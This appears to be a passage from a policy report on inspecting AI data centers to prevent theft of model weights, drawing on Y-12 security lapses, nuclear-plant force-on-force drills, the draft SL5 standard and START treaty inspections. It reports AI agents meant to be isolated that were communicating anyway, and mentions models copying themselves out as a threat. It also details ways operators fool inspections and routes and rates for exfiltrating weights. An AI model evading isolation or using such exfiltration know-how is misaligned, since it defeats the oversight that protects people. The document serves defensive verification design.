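The repair backlog built up partly because Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" instead of "critical", which allowed repairs to wait. The Energy Department required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, but NNSA's own policy set no deadline. A senior contractor official first said that critical repairs had to be done in five to ten days, then conceded that this was only a goal.

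Y-12 was also in the middle of an $85 million security upgrade, and the people who should have been repairing the old equipment were installing the new equipment. According to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014), headquarters had recommended cutting the number of alarm technicians when the site was asking for more. A visitor in the spring of 2012 would have seen a lot of new equipment being installed and might well have left with a good impression. AI data centers are likely to be in this state much of the time, since their operators keep expanding them.

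Within 24 hours of the break-in, officials had reclassified the cameras as critical and begun repairs, though one of the repaired cameras failed again within days. An operator could also rush repairs before an inspection, but a burst of repair tickets closed that week, some of them months old, would reveal the last-minute preparation, as would a batch of badges cancelled the evening before.

### How the guards' test reached a patrol car

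After the break-in, the Energy Department sent its Office of Health, Safety and Security to inspect the whole security organization at Y-12. The inspection began on August 27 and included a written test of the guards' knowledge. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, the night before the test, an inspector riding in a patrol car with a guard supervisor noticed a copy of the test in the car. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the copy got there.

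The inspecting office had emailed the test and its answers, in encrypted form, to B&W and to NNSA's local office so that they could check the test for accuracy. The recipients were "trusted agents", people at a site who help to prepare a test and are supposed to keep it secret. The office did not mention this in the email and asked only for comments. B&W forwarded the email to a manager at the guard contractor who was not a trusted agent, and the manager sent it to two officers. One of them supplied the comments, then told a daily supervisors' meeting about some revised "job knowledge questions" and emailed them to the shift captains with the answers still attached. At least two captains passed the file on. A lieutenant made copies for the guards and forwarded the file to subordinates, one of whom gave it to the official with the patrol car.

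Everyone at the guard contractor who gave evidence denied any intent to cheat and said they had thought the document was a training aid. The Inspector General had no direct evidence against this but doubted it, since the first page was clearly marked as a test and supervisors claimed not to have noticed. The officer's email to the captains, dated August 23, also warned that it "would not be a good idea" for a guard to have the questions in hand during an audit. The contractor's written defense included a second copy of the email without this warning. The officer said that he had edited the email, changed his mind and then printed the wrong version by mistake. The Inspector General could not establish whether this was true. The contractor fired the officer. The report calls the failure to protect the test "inexplicable and inexcusable".

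NNSA and the Inspector General disagreed about the cause. NNSA blamed a contractor official who had abused the role of trusted agent, and denied that its own oversight system had contributed. The Inspector General agreed that the contractor had failed but questioned why it had been given the test at all. The federal security official at Y-12 had also received the test for comment. Friedman (2013), in *Nuclear Security*, told Congress that this official said reviewing the test was not his role and that he did not know the site's procedures well enough, which left only the contractor to check a test of its own guards.

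NNSA's explanation fits the events of that week better, since the test would have stayed secret if one person had not forwarded it. But the Inspector General's is more useful for preventing the next leak. A B&W official admitted to handling test materials in a similar way at another high-security site, which the Center for Public Integrity identified as Pantex. If the practice was normal at two sites, it was more than one person's lapse. The inspectors found the leak only because one of them happened to look around a car.

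An international inspection body would have the same difficulty, and probably more of it, because its staff would know even less about a particular data center than the federal official knew about Y-12. They would need someone to tell them whether a question made sense there. They could send the operator a pool of several hundred questions to check, then draw twenty on the morning of the test. Even if guards saw the pool in advance, memorizing several hundred correct answers about the site's procedures would more or less teach them the job.

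### Earlier leaks at Oak Ridge

An earlier test at Y-12 had also been compromised. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) examines one of the mock attacks used to test guards there, held on June 26, 2003. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four scenarios. They won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. Two of the participating guards had watched the simulations the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did, but the simulations made it possible to tell the attackers' target from their first moves. The Inspector General considered the results tainted.

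The manager was suspicious only because he or she could compare the results with a prediction. Inspectors at a data center could likewise write down, before each drill, how long they expect the guards to take and where they expect trouble. If the guards then do far better than the layout and staffing should allow, the inspectors have a reason to ask who knew about the drill.

The Inspector General's staff went on to interview more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several of them described leaks going back to the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would choose and whether there would be a diversion. They also described other ways of cheating:

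- Managers replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones.
- Six or seven extra armed guards waited on stand-by.
- Someone parked trucks where the defenders could use them as cover.
- Guards put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that register a simulated hit.

No documents confirmed any of this, and two employees whom the witnesses named denied leaking anything. The Inspector General still found the testimony credible and compelling. The guard contractor both helped plan the tests and took part in them, and the report recommends stronger barriers between the two roles. Eight years later, the written test leaked because of a similarly weak barrier.

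### Force-on-force exercises

A mock attack of this kind is called a force-on-force exercise. It tests fences, cameras, guards and plans together, which checking a single device cannot do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear power plants, runs the most regular program and has evaluated each site every three years.

Inspectors spend a planning week at the plant, according to a background paper by the NRC staff. They tour the site, study the defense plan and work through possible attacks on a tabletop. They write the scenarios and give them to a trained team of mock attackers, who plan and rehearse the details. Two weeks later everyone returns for exercise week. The attackers try to reach a set of equipment whose loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides fire blanks, and laser gear registers the hits. Controllers monitor the exercise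 and enforce its rules. The exercise is effective if the guards protect the chosen equipment and ineffective if the attackers "destroy" all of it.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* counts 33 exercises in 2025. Thirty were effective, two were ineffective and one was marginal, meaning the attackers reached part of the equipment. The NRC canceled three more, two because of weather.

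A force-on-force exercise can't be a surprise, because if people with rifles ran at a nuclear plant unannounced, the guards might kill them. The plant also needs two sets of guards, one to take part and one to go on protecting the site with live ammunition, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains. It has to arrange extra shifts, safety briefings and equipment, so it must know the dates well ahead. The exercise therefore measures how well guards can fight when they are prepared, but the intruders at Y-12 didn't need to outfight anyone. It gives little evidence of whether guards are alert at four in the morning on an ordinary Saturday.

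Between the two visits, the inspectors also give the plant the detailed attack plans so that its staff can prepare the controllers. The plant can object to anything it considers unrealistic. The test depends on those staff telling the guards nothing, just as the written test at Y-12 depended on its trusted agents.

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners gave plant operators a larger role in writing the scenarios. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will only observe one exercise that the operator runs, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calls the future version a "stage-managed event" in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*. The NRC's staff list independent attackers, standardized laser gear and NRC-written scenarios as the three safeguards against conflicts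 of interest. None of them applies when the NRC only observes an operator's exercise.

The case for the change is that plant security has improved, that the exercises are a burden, and that no year since 2018 has had more than two ineffective ones. But the NRC designed those exercises, so their results are weak evidence about what operators will find when they design their own. The staff also write that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that security plans don't show. An international body would come under the same pressure to save money by letting operators test themselves, so before its first inspection it should settle who writes the scenarios.

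For a data center, a full force-on-force exercise is probably worth its cost only at the highest security levels. Each live test at Y-12 in 2003 cost between $50,000 and $85,000. Such an exercise would also test for a fairly narrow threat, since most ways to steal weights involve a network or an insider rather than an armed assault. Smaller tests would more closely target the kinds of failures that occurred at Y-12.

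### Inspecting the guards at a data center

The guards on duty during an announced visit may not be the usual ones, or the usual number. After learning about the stand-by guards, the contractor at Oak Ridge began taking a "snapshot", recording where every guard was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions. An inspector can take a snapshot on arrival, then compare the headcount with the rosters and payroll for three ordinary months. If 14 guards are on shift today and the payroll shows nine on a typical night, the inspector should take five out of any drill.

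Training records can also be unreliable. A 2005 inspection at Oak Ridge found that guards had spent about 40 percent less time on combat refresher training than planned, that the contractor had reported the planned hours as actual ones, and that guards had signed attendance sheets for training they never received. An inspector can ask a guard to show what to do when a rack alarm goes off, which takes five minutes and can't be falsified in advance. The Department of Energy's *Physical Security Systems* (2017), a guide for its own inspectors, has an appendix of performance tests for personnel and procedures.

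Response drills should take place at times the guards don't know in advance. This is possible even on an announced visit if the inspector stays for several days and can enter at night. After the break-in, Poneman told Congress that the Energy Department was adding tests with little or no notice. Because armed guards may respond to a drill, someone at the data center has to know about it and be able to call it off. That person should learn of it only a few minutes beforehand and stay beside the inspector, without a phone, until it is over. This limits the time in which word can spread, which was at least six days for the written test at Y-12.

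The drill should look like something a tired guard could explain away. An inspector could have a person in a contractor's vest open a rack at 4 a.m. with no work order and start removing a drive, then see whether anyone comes to check. The inspector should time the response, as in the alarm tests for secure rooms, and note whether the guard looked at the scene, used a working camera and challenged the person. One success is weak evidence, because guards who fail a third of the time would still have a 13 percent chance of passing five drills in a row, and about a 2 percent chance of passing ten. Ten drills spread over every shift is a reasonable target for a week-long visit.

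Real alarms are also worth studying, because nobody rehearsed for them. The monitoring station's log should show when each alarm sounded and when a guard acknowledged it. If guards clear most alarms within three seconds, they are probably not looking at the cameras first. The inspector can also pick a few alarms from past months, ask for the radio recordings, and treat any missing recording as a finding. At Y-12, supervisors sent the first two officers by cell phone, against the rules, so investigators had no complete recording of what people said that night.

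To check the equipment, the inspector should ask for every repair ticket since the last visit, open or closed, and work out how long each device was out of service. The figures should be broken down by area, because an average for the whole site can mislead. If one camera out of 200 is broken for six months and the rest work, the site can truthfully report that its cameras were available 99.5 percent of the time, even if the broken one covered the door to the weights. The NRC requires power plants to report the availability of their intrusion detection systems every quarter, and its inspectors check the data for accuracy. A license for AI training could require the same.

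Because an operator could falsify the repair tickets, the inspector should compare them with invoices for spare parts and gate records of visiting repair technicians. A site that tests its equipment thoroughly will find more faults than one that only checks that each camera shows a picture, so a long backlog in honest records doesn't prove that security is bad. If inspectors penalized every open ticket, operators would have a reason to stop writing them. Inspectors can learn more by asking how long the faults near the weights have lasted and whether the guards on shift know about them.

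## The draft SL5 standard: checking that the weights' network is isolated

Fences and guards can't stop someone from sending the weights out over a network cable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* includes a network design meant to prevent this, along with physical rules largely copied from those for SCIFs. Its network rules are specific enough for an inspector to work from, but some of the most important numbers are still missing.

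### Who wrote it, and what they have not settled

Lisa Thiergart, Philip Reiner and four colleagues wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. The task force wants American AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to its publication *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 people worked on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

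The companies that would face inspection have therefore had a say in the rules. This makes the rules more likely to be workable, but an international body would want to be sure that nobody had softened them. There is little sign of softening in the network rules, since they might stop companies from training a model across several sites.

The draft is version 0.1, dated March 2026, and its authors expect to change it a good deal. Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier companies, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

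The draft SL5 standard identifies three open questions: whether private companies can vet their staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned, and whether several encryptors are enough to protect a long-distance link from a capable state. An appendix adds a fourth question, how low the cap on outbound data should be, which matters more to an inspector. Until someone settles it, an inspector can measure the cap but can't say whether it is low enough.

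### The network on paper

The draft is mainly for a company that uses its best models internally to automate its own research, so the protected network can do without an internet connection. The air gap surrounds the whole network, which may include several data centers and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links.

This network contains the weight enclaves, where the company trains the model, runs it and studies its internals. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network link may run directly from one enclave to another. Only software that the company has tested, approved and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. Experiments designed and carried out by AI models run in the rest of the network, outside the enclaves.

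The model's answers have to leave the enclave, so the draft caps the rate of outbound data instead of blocking it. Hardware enforces the cap, so it should hold even if an attacker has taken over the software. A cap also works against methods of theft that nobody has thought of. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center over the network, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way. Guo and Tomlinson also mention rate limits as an option for some high-security data centers, but don't suggest a rate either.

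The draft requires traffic between sites to pass through at least two encryptors in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Each encryptor needs validation to level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption equipment. Where enclave traffic leaves the Red Zone, the cable must run in a protected distribution system, meaning hardened conduit or a carrier with an alarm. Ordinary SCIFs need this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic too.

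### Following the cables

A large data hall has too many cables to trace, but only a cable that crosses the boundary can carry the weights out. The inspector should start in the room where outside lines enter the building, then go around the walls of the Red Zone. An operator who has followed SCIF rules will already have the required list of every cable that leaves the room. If 60 cables cross the wall and each takes eight minutes to trace, one inspector needs a working day.

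The inspector should compare the building with the network diagram in both directions. Choosing a link on the diagram and finding it in the building tests whether the diagram is accurate about the links it includes. To find a link that somebody left off the diagram, the inspector has to choose a cable in the building and look for it on the diagram. The inspector should follow each cable to its far end, because a label only records what someone intended when they attached it. A single undeclared optical fiber running at 400 gigabits per second could carry a 2-terabyte copy of the weights out in 40 seconds.

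Some cables can leave the Red Zone without belonging to the protected network. Alarm sensors have to be connected to a monitoring station, and cooling and power equipment is often connected to a control room elsewhere. The inspector needs to establish that none of these cables connects to a server anywhere along its route.

Management networks, which IAPS lists as a separate route for stolen weights, take longer to check. A hall with 2,000 servers may have 2,000 management ports, but at 48 cables per switch, these connect to only about 40 switches. Few cables lead onward from those switches, and the inspector can follow all of them. The inspector is probably more likely to find a forgotten line that a supplier uses for remote maintenance than a spy's cable, but the forgotten line is nearly as bad. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating management networks and treating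 them as "Tier-0", the most sensitive class of system.

The inspector should also look for data transfer nodes, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as gateways that move data at high speed between outside storage and the data center's own. These nodes are normal in an AI data center, but one connected to an air-gapped network would be a serious violation.

The protected cable runs are easy to check where they are visible. The inspector walks the route, looks for breaks in the conduit and has someone open an access cover to see whether the alarm goes off. It is harder to tell which connections the requirement covers. The draft applies it to all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, but elsewhere describes it as a measure for nearby connections. An operator is unlikely to lay alarmed conduit from a data center in Texas to an office in San Francisco. The inspector would need a ruling on the requirement's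 scope before the visit to avoid a dispute with the operator during it.

The wording on wireless equipment also matters. The draft bans wireless devices from Red Zones and requires staff to physically remove or disable the wireless parts of all other equipment. An inspector can open a few machines and see that the wireless card is gone, and it will stay gone unless someone installs another. If staff have only disabled the card, someone may be able to switch it back on later. A radio receiver detects only devices that are transmitting while it is in use.

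### Checks that need a technician

Many of the network rules concern how devices behave, which a person can't see by walking past them. The checks in the right-hand column require logging in to equipment, sending test traffic or interrupting a connection.

| Rule in the draft | What a walk-through can show | What needs technical access |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connections | Where the boundary cables go | Which ports are active, and when each was last in use |
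| Cap on outbound data | A limiting device on the line | The real speed, and the total sent since the last visit |
| Paired encryptors | Two makes, one after the other | Whether both are encrypting, and with which firmware |
| No wireless | Antennas, phones, missing wireless cards | Signals in the air, settings of disabled parts |
| Only signed software in the enclave | Nothing | Whether an unsigned test program fails to start |

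An inspector can read the encryptors' model numbers and look them up in the public list of validated products. The draft counts two encryptors as different if different companies make them, though they may still contain the same chip or software library. Even if both are installed and powered on, traffic could be going around one of them. The test is to switch off each encryptor in turn, which should cut the link. If traffic continues, someone has wired in a bypass.

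An operator could have an innocent reason for a bypass, since a failed encryptor would otherwise stop work at two sites. The draft SL5 standard lists backup arrangements for encryptors among its unsolved problems. Inspectors should expect operators to improvise backups until there is a good solution.

Operators will be reluctant to let a foreign inspector log in to anything. A firewall's settings show an attacker where to look for weaknesses, and a measuring instrument the inspector plugs in could be a listening device. A reasonable compromise is for the operator's technician to type while the inspector watches, and for any instrument that has touched the network to stay at the site.

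The inspector then has to trust that the screen shows the device in the rack and not a recording or a copy. A simple check is to plug a cable into an unused port and see whether the screen registers it. Unplugging a cable in use would be just as convincing, but Guo and Tomlinson warn that the failure of one machine can halt a training run of several weeks.

The draft also requires operators to run exfiltration tests, in which someone tries to get data out of the protected network. It doesn't set a frequency, so the operator chooses one. An inspector can read the results of past tests and ask for a new one on the spot. If the defense succeeded in every past test, the inspector should ask who designed them, for the same reasons as with the guards' tests at Oak Ridge.

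### How low the cap has to be

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, each stored in two bytes. A full copy is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which an uncapped 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry in about 27 minutes. To keep a full copy from leaking within a year (about 31.5 million seconds), the cap has to be below about 0.5 megabits per second.

This calculation assumes that the thief needs the whole copy and that the cap applies to all outbound links combined, throughout the year. It also assumes, pessimistically, that the thief can use the entire capacity. If the company's own work uses half of it, the theft takes two years.

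The calculation's weakest assumption is that nobody shrinks the weights first. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI hardware increasingly uses number formats that take one byte instead of two. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, though its full tests used small models. The table shows how shrinking the weights affects the cap. The last column gives the number of people the capped link could serve if each received 5,000 words a day (about 30 kilobytes of plain text), spread evenly over the day.

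| Size of the copy | Cap that delays it for a year | Text users the link could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes (two bytes per parameter) | 507 kilobits per second | 180,000 |
| 1 terabyte (one byte per parameter) | 254 kilobits per second | 90,000 |
| 125 gigabytes (the 2-terabyte copy shrunk 16 times) | 32 kilobits per second | 11,000 |
| 20 gigabytes (shrunk 100 times) | 5 kilobits per second | 1,800 |

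Even the lowest cap in the table would be enough for a research staff that mostly reads text. None of the caps would come close to allowing enough traffic to serve the public, and images or video would use up the capacity much sooner. The draft suggests saving capacity by summarizing results inside the enclave, or by removing the model's long intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker model outside, which then writes the full text. Text compresses much better than weights do, so compression helps a defender fit useful traffic under the cap more than it helps a thief get the model out.

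The one-year period is a choice, because the draft requires only that caps make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales". An operator who thought a week acceptable could allow 26 megabits per second. A cap only delays theft, so the period should depend on how quickly the company would notice a leak. A standard for international use would have to specify both the period and the assumed size of the copy, or two inspectors could measure the same link and disagree about whether it passes.

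### Measuring the cap

To measure the cap, the inspector has a technician send a file of random data out of the enclave and times the transfer. At 0.5 megabits per second, a file of 37.5 megabytes takes ten minutes. If it arrives in three seconds, the link is running at 100 megabits per second. The file should be large enough to take several minutes, because some limiters allow a short burst at full speed before slowing the transfer. The technician should also send files over every outbound link at the same time, because four links that are each capped at 0.5 megabits per second can together leak the model in three months.

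Some proposals would also limit the bandwidth between groups of chips inside a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works through an example with groups of 128 chips, in which the limit is meant to prevent large training runs rather than theft. An inspector could check such limits in much the same way but would have many more links to test.

The cap's security depends on how the operator built it. If it is a setting on a fast switch, an administrator can lift it in ten seconds, copy the weights in 27 minutes and then restore it. A component that can't physically go any faster is much safer, because a thief would have to replace it. The inspector's test would give the same result for both. The draft requires enforcement in hardware, but a switch is hardware too, so the inspector should ask what it would take to make the link run ten times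 faster. If an administrator could do it with a command, the cap doesn't serve the rule's purpose.

The speed test applies only to the day of the visit. A counter of all the data that has left since the last inspection covers the whole period, provided that nobody can reset it. If the counter on the only outbound link shows 300 gigabytes for the year, no full 2-terabyte copy has crossed that link. But two copies compressed to a sixteenth of their size would fit in 300 gigabytes, so how much reassurance the counter gives depends on how much compression the inspector is willing to rule out.

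### Drives

The cap on network traffic doesn't limit what someone can carry out on a removable drive. A 2-terabyte drive can be the size of a stick of gum, and a person who takes one on a six-hour flight moves data at about 740 megabits per second, nearly 1,500 times the cap. The two-person rule and the search at the mantrap have to prevent this.

The draft makes the use of drives routine, because it requires any transfer above the cap to leave an enclave on encrypted physical media. Full copies of the weights may therefore leave the building with the operator's permission. Drives will probably also bring in training data, and a drive that brings data in can carry something else out.

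An inspector can check this by accounting for every drive in the transfer log. Each should have a departure, an arrival and a record of its erasure or destruction. Choosing five drives from last year's log and asking to see them, or proof of what happened to them, would take an hour or two. The inspector should also ask who holds the encryption keys. If the courier can get the key, encryption protects the weights from someone who steals the drive in transit but not from the courier.

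### What the visit misses

An operator who knows the inspection date can unplug a forbidden link the evening before and reconnect it once the inspector has left. The port's records may show traffic up to that evening, if the device keeps them and nobody has cleared them. A spare fiber that has never carried traffic leaves no such trace. The inspector can count the spare fibers that cross the boundary and ask for their removal, but can't know what someone will connect after the visit.

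Separation can also fail without a new cable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reported that AI agents OpenAI meant to isolate from one another had been communicating. The draft standard counts models that try to copy themselves out of the network as a threat, but version 0.1 has no measures aimed specifically at them.

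Authorized users at other sites are harder to inspect than cables. In the data center, the inspector can see a line to the San Francisco office but not who is using it, and an attacker with an employee's credentials may look the same in the log as the employee. To address this, the draft applies the Red Zone rules to the office as well and requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. Checking the office requires a separate visit. If inspectors are at both ends on the same day, the one at the data center can ask the operator to interrupt the link while the other checks whether the office loses its connection. This would confirm that the line reaches the office, as the diagram shows, but not that it has no other endpoints.

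Remote staff can also give away research ideas, and a cap low enough to prevent that would stop the work.

The largest gap is probably that inspecting an enclave at one site doesn't show whether copies of the weights at other sites are secure. The draft allows several enclaves, each of which may hold a full copy, and there may also be backups and old checkpoints.

The transfer log can help here too, because it records where the drives went. If one went to an address that isn't on the list of licensed sites, inspectors should go there next. They can also check, without any access, whether customers can use the model over the internet. If customers can, a copy must be running outside the protected network, which has no systems that the public can reach. The company may reply that the model is not one of its "covered models", because the draft lets each company set its own threshold for what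 counts as covered. A license would therefore have to name the models it applies to.

### Whether anyone can train a model this way

An obvious objection to isolating the network is that training usually depends on outside connections. Guo and Tomlinson write that training and AI services often rely on data streamed in from outside in real time. Researchers want to change code and test it immediately, and companies that run out of power or space at one site want to train across several. If the rules prevent this work, operators will either refuse them or quietly break them, and an inspector will see them followed only on the day of the visit.

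Under the draft, new outside data goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic screening looks for anything designed to corrupt a model, people review what it flags, and only data that passes moves on. An inspector can follow one batch through the records. According to the draft, current screening doesn't stop sophisticated attackers, so this process lets an isolated network take in outside data but doesn't make that data safe. It may still be enough to prevent theft, as long as nothing can travel back out.

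Staff access is easier to reconcile with the rules. Most researchers would work in the wider network, where they can experiment freely, and only systems that need the weights would go into the enclave. The burden falls on people who study or modify the model directly, because the draft bans interactive coding in the enclave and they would have to test and sign every program before running it. Researchers who are used to trying 30 small changes in an afternoon will resent this, so inspectors should look for workarounds in these teams, such as a second copy of the weights on a more convenient machine.

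The draft acknowledges that it has no good answer for links between sites. When several sites train one model together, they have to keep exchanging gradients, the corrections each site calculates for the weights. For the trillion-parameter model, one uncompressed set of gradients can be as large as the weights, and sending a set that size through the 0.5-megabit cap would take a year. The draft suggests, speculatively, that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day on physical drives, and it invites better ideas. For now, a company that needs several sites to train a model can't follow the draft without changing how it trains.

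*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from MIRI, a US nonprofit that works on AI risk, argues against insisting on a perfect air gap. Tolerating small leaks makes the defenses much cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, even a fairly small model, with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, would take more than three years to leak. The argument is strong where the weights are the only thing to protect. It also suits inspectors, who can measure a leak rate but can never prove that no leak exists.

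Other proposals would isolate the data center more strictly and give up training there. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that only run finished models, with fixed software and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Comer and Young's *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar design, with no networking, few people on site and users who can tolerate delays. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited potential. RAND accepts that such restrictions rule out most ordinary uses and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

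A facility like this would be far easier to inspect than a training site. Its software and wiring should be the same at every visit, so any difference is a finding. A license could require this kind of isolation for finished weights and accept a capped, busier network during training. But the looser rules would still apply in the last weeks of training, when a model is already worth stealing.

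## Missile treaty inspections: counting and identifying hardware

An inspector who has traced the cables still has to check that the connected machines are the ones the operator declared. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles. START, signed in 1991, and its successor New START, signed in 2010, limited how many long-range missiles and bombers each side could have. Each side told the other what it had and where. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, inspections under START served to confirm this information and deter cheating.

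### Choosing the base after landing

The US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* describes START's routine visit, the data update inspection. The visiting side gave at least 16 hours' notice before its team landed, without naming the base it would inspect. The team leader named the base between four and 24 hours after landing. The host then had one hour to stop missiles, and any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold one, from leaving that base.

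When the inspection team reached the base, an escort told its leader how many missiles and launchers were there, provided a site diagram showing where each one was, and explained why any were absent. Up to ten inspectors then had 24 hours to check this information. They could stand at the exits, and no vehicle could leave until they had searched it or decided not to.

Each side could make 15 of these visits a year, with no more than two to any one facility. START allowed 28 short-notice inspections of all types, while New START allowed only 18, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. But New START had only 35 Russian sites to cover, while START had 70 across four countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group. It quotes Admiral Mullen, then the top US military officer, as saying this meant "almost twice as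 many inspections per facility". That is true only if each of New START's ten larger visits counts as two, because each combined two kinds of START inspection. Counting each visit once, the rate rose from 0.40 to 0.51 per site per year.

At either rate, many sites would go a year without a visit. The quota can still deter cheating because the host doesn't know which sites the inspectors will choose and has to keep all of them compliant.

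Announcing an inspection of a single data center removes the operator's uncertainty about which site will be inspected, but the inspector can restore some uncertainty by choosing the racks only after arriving. The operator may have a month's notice of the visit but only a few minutes' notice that the inspector wants to see rack 14 in row C. If the operator says that rack is down for maintenance, the inspector can check another and return to rack 14 later.

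### Numbers that the host applies

Counting the missiles at a base would not show whether each was one the host had declared, so the treaties used unique identifiers. FAS's *Annex 1*, a copy of START's annexes, defines a unique identifier as a non-repeating production number. START gave inspectors access to these numbers only for missiles designed for mobile launchers. New START extended the system to every long-range missile and heavy bomber, according to NTI's *Annex on Inspection Activities*. The host applied the number using its own technology, was not allowed to change it, and had to repeat it on the missile's canister. Inspectors read it from a spot the escort chose.

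The numbers could expose an undeclared missile even though each side numbered its own, because the two sides had already exchanged their lists. An undeclared missile would carry either a number that wasn't on the list or a copy of a declared missile's number. With a copied number, the host would have to make sure that inspectors never saw both missiles.

Missiles are also large, which made the inspectors' work easier. The equipment list in the US State Department's *Annex 8 Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* begins with five 30-meter measuring tapes and ten 3-meter ones for each American team. The freeze on movement could exempt any vehicle too small to hold a missile. A storage drive fits in a pocket, so a freeze at a data center would have to cover every person and bag leaving the building.

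### A declared list for a data center

The operator would list every accelerator, server, storage drive and network device, with its model, serial number, firmware version and position by hall, row, rack and slot. The operator would have to update the list constantly, because if 3 percent of 100,000 devices fail each year, staff replace about 250 a month.

The inspector should get the current list before naming any racks, or the operator could edit it to match what those racks hold. An operator who doesn't want to reveal the whole list could hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of each rack's entries, with random text mixed in so that nobody can guess the entries. When the inspector picks a rack, the operator reveals its entries and the random text, and the inspector checks that they produce the same fingerprint. If the operator had changed an entry, the fingerprint would be different.

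As with the network diagram, the inspector at the rack looks both for listed drives that are missing and for installed drives that are not on the list.

Rows of racks look alike, so the inspector also has to confirm that this is the right one. START had a procedure for this at certain missile silos that the host declared empty. The host supplied two satellite receivers, which the inspectors tested at the airport and sealed in a case. The case stayed sealed until the team reached the silo and used the receivers to check its coordinates. Satellite signals rarely reach the inside of a data hall, but the inspector can count rows from a fixed point such as a fire door, which is harder to move than a rack label.

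The treaties also show how an operator could hide unrelated secrets during a count. When START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host could cover them. The inspectors could measure hard covers beforehand, then view the covered warheads for up to 15 minutes from no more than five meters away. This let them count the warheads without learning their design. A data center operator could similarly cover everything on a rack except the serial numbers, as long as the inspector first looked under the cover for extra devices.

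### Why drives and network cards matter more than accelerators

Most proposals for data center inspection would have inspectors count AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. These measures make sense for an agreement that limits training, since nobody can train a large model without many chips, but they are much less useful against theft of the weights.

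An accelerator holds weights in its memory while it runs a model, but the memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a stolen accelerator probably contains no weights. A storage drive keeps its contents without power, and a single drive can hold the whole model. All the data entering or leaving a server over the main network passes through a network card, which runs its own firmware, so an altered card could send copies of the data somewhere else.

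The two purposes also require different levels of accuracy. Suppose a hall has 2,000 servers, each with eight accelerators and eight drives. Sixteen missing accelerators would be 0.1 percent of the hall's computing power, which hardly matters to a limit on training, but 16 missing drives may have carried 16 copies of the model out of the building. An inventory meant to protect weights therefore has to account for every missing drive.

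The inspector can do this by comparing the number of drives bought with the number accounted for. For example, an operator may have bought 17,000 drives, of which 16,000 are in servers, 400 are in the storeroom, and 550 have destruction records. That leaves 50 to explain. The inspector can check the purchase figure against the drive manufacturer's sales records, which are useful because the operator doesn't write them.

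A thief could also remove a drive, copy it and put it back before the visit, and the inspector's count would still be correct. But most modern drives record how many times they have been switched on and how much data has been read from them. The eight drives in a server normally start up together, so if seven show 12 starts and the eighth shows 14, the inspector should ask why. The eighth may be a second-hand replacement, in which case the repair records should show the swap. This check doesn't detect a thief who copied the drive without removing it.

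### How many devices to check

The inspector can't check everything, so the number to check depends on how many altered devices the sample should be able to catch. Suppose there are N devices, of which d are altered, and the inspector checks n at random. Each altered device has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the inspector needs

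n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/d))

If 100 of 100,000 devices are altered, 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.9705, so the inspector has to check about 2,950 devices. The last column of the table assumes ten inspectors, the maximum team size under START, working in pairs around the clock and taking a minute per device.

| Altered devices among 100,000 | Devices to check for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Time for five pairs |
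|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1 hour |
| 100 | 2,950 | 10 hours |
| 10 | 25,900 | 3.6 days |
| 1 | 95,000 | 13 days |

Like opening walls at random, checking a sample of devices can reveal widespread tampering or sloppy records, but it will probably miss a single altered device, even though one is enough to steal the weights.

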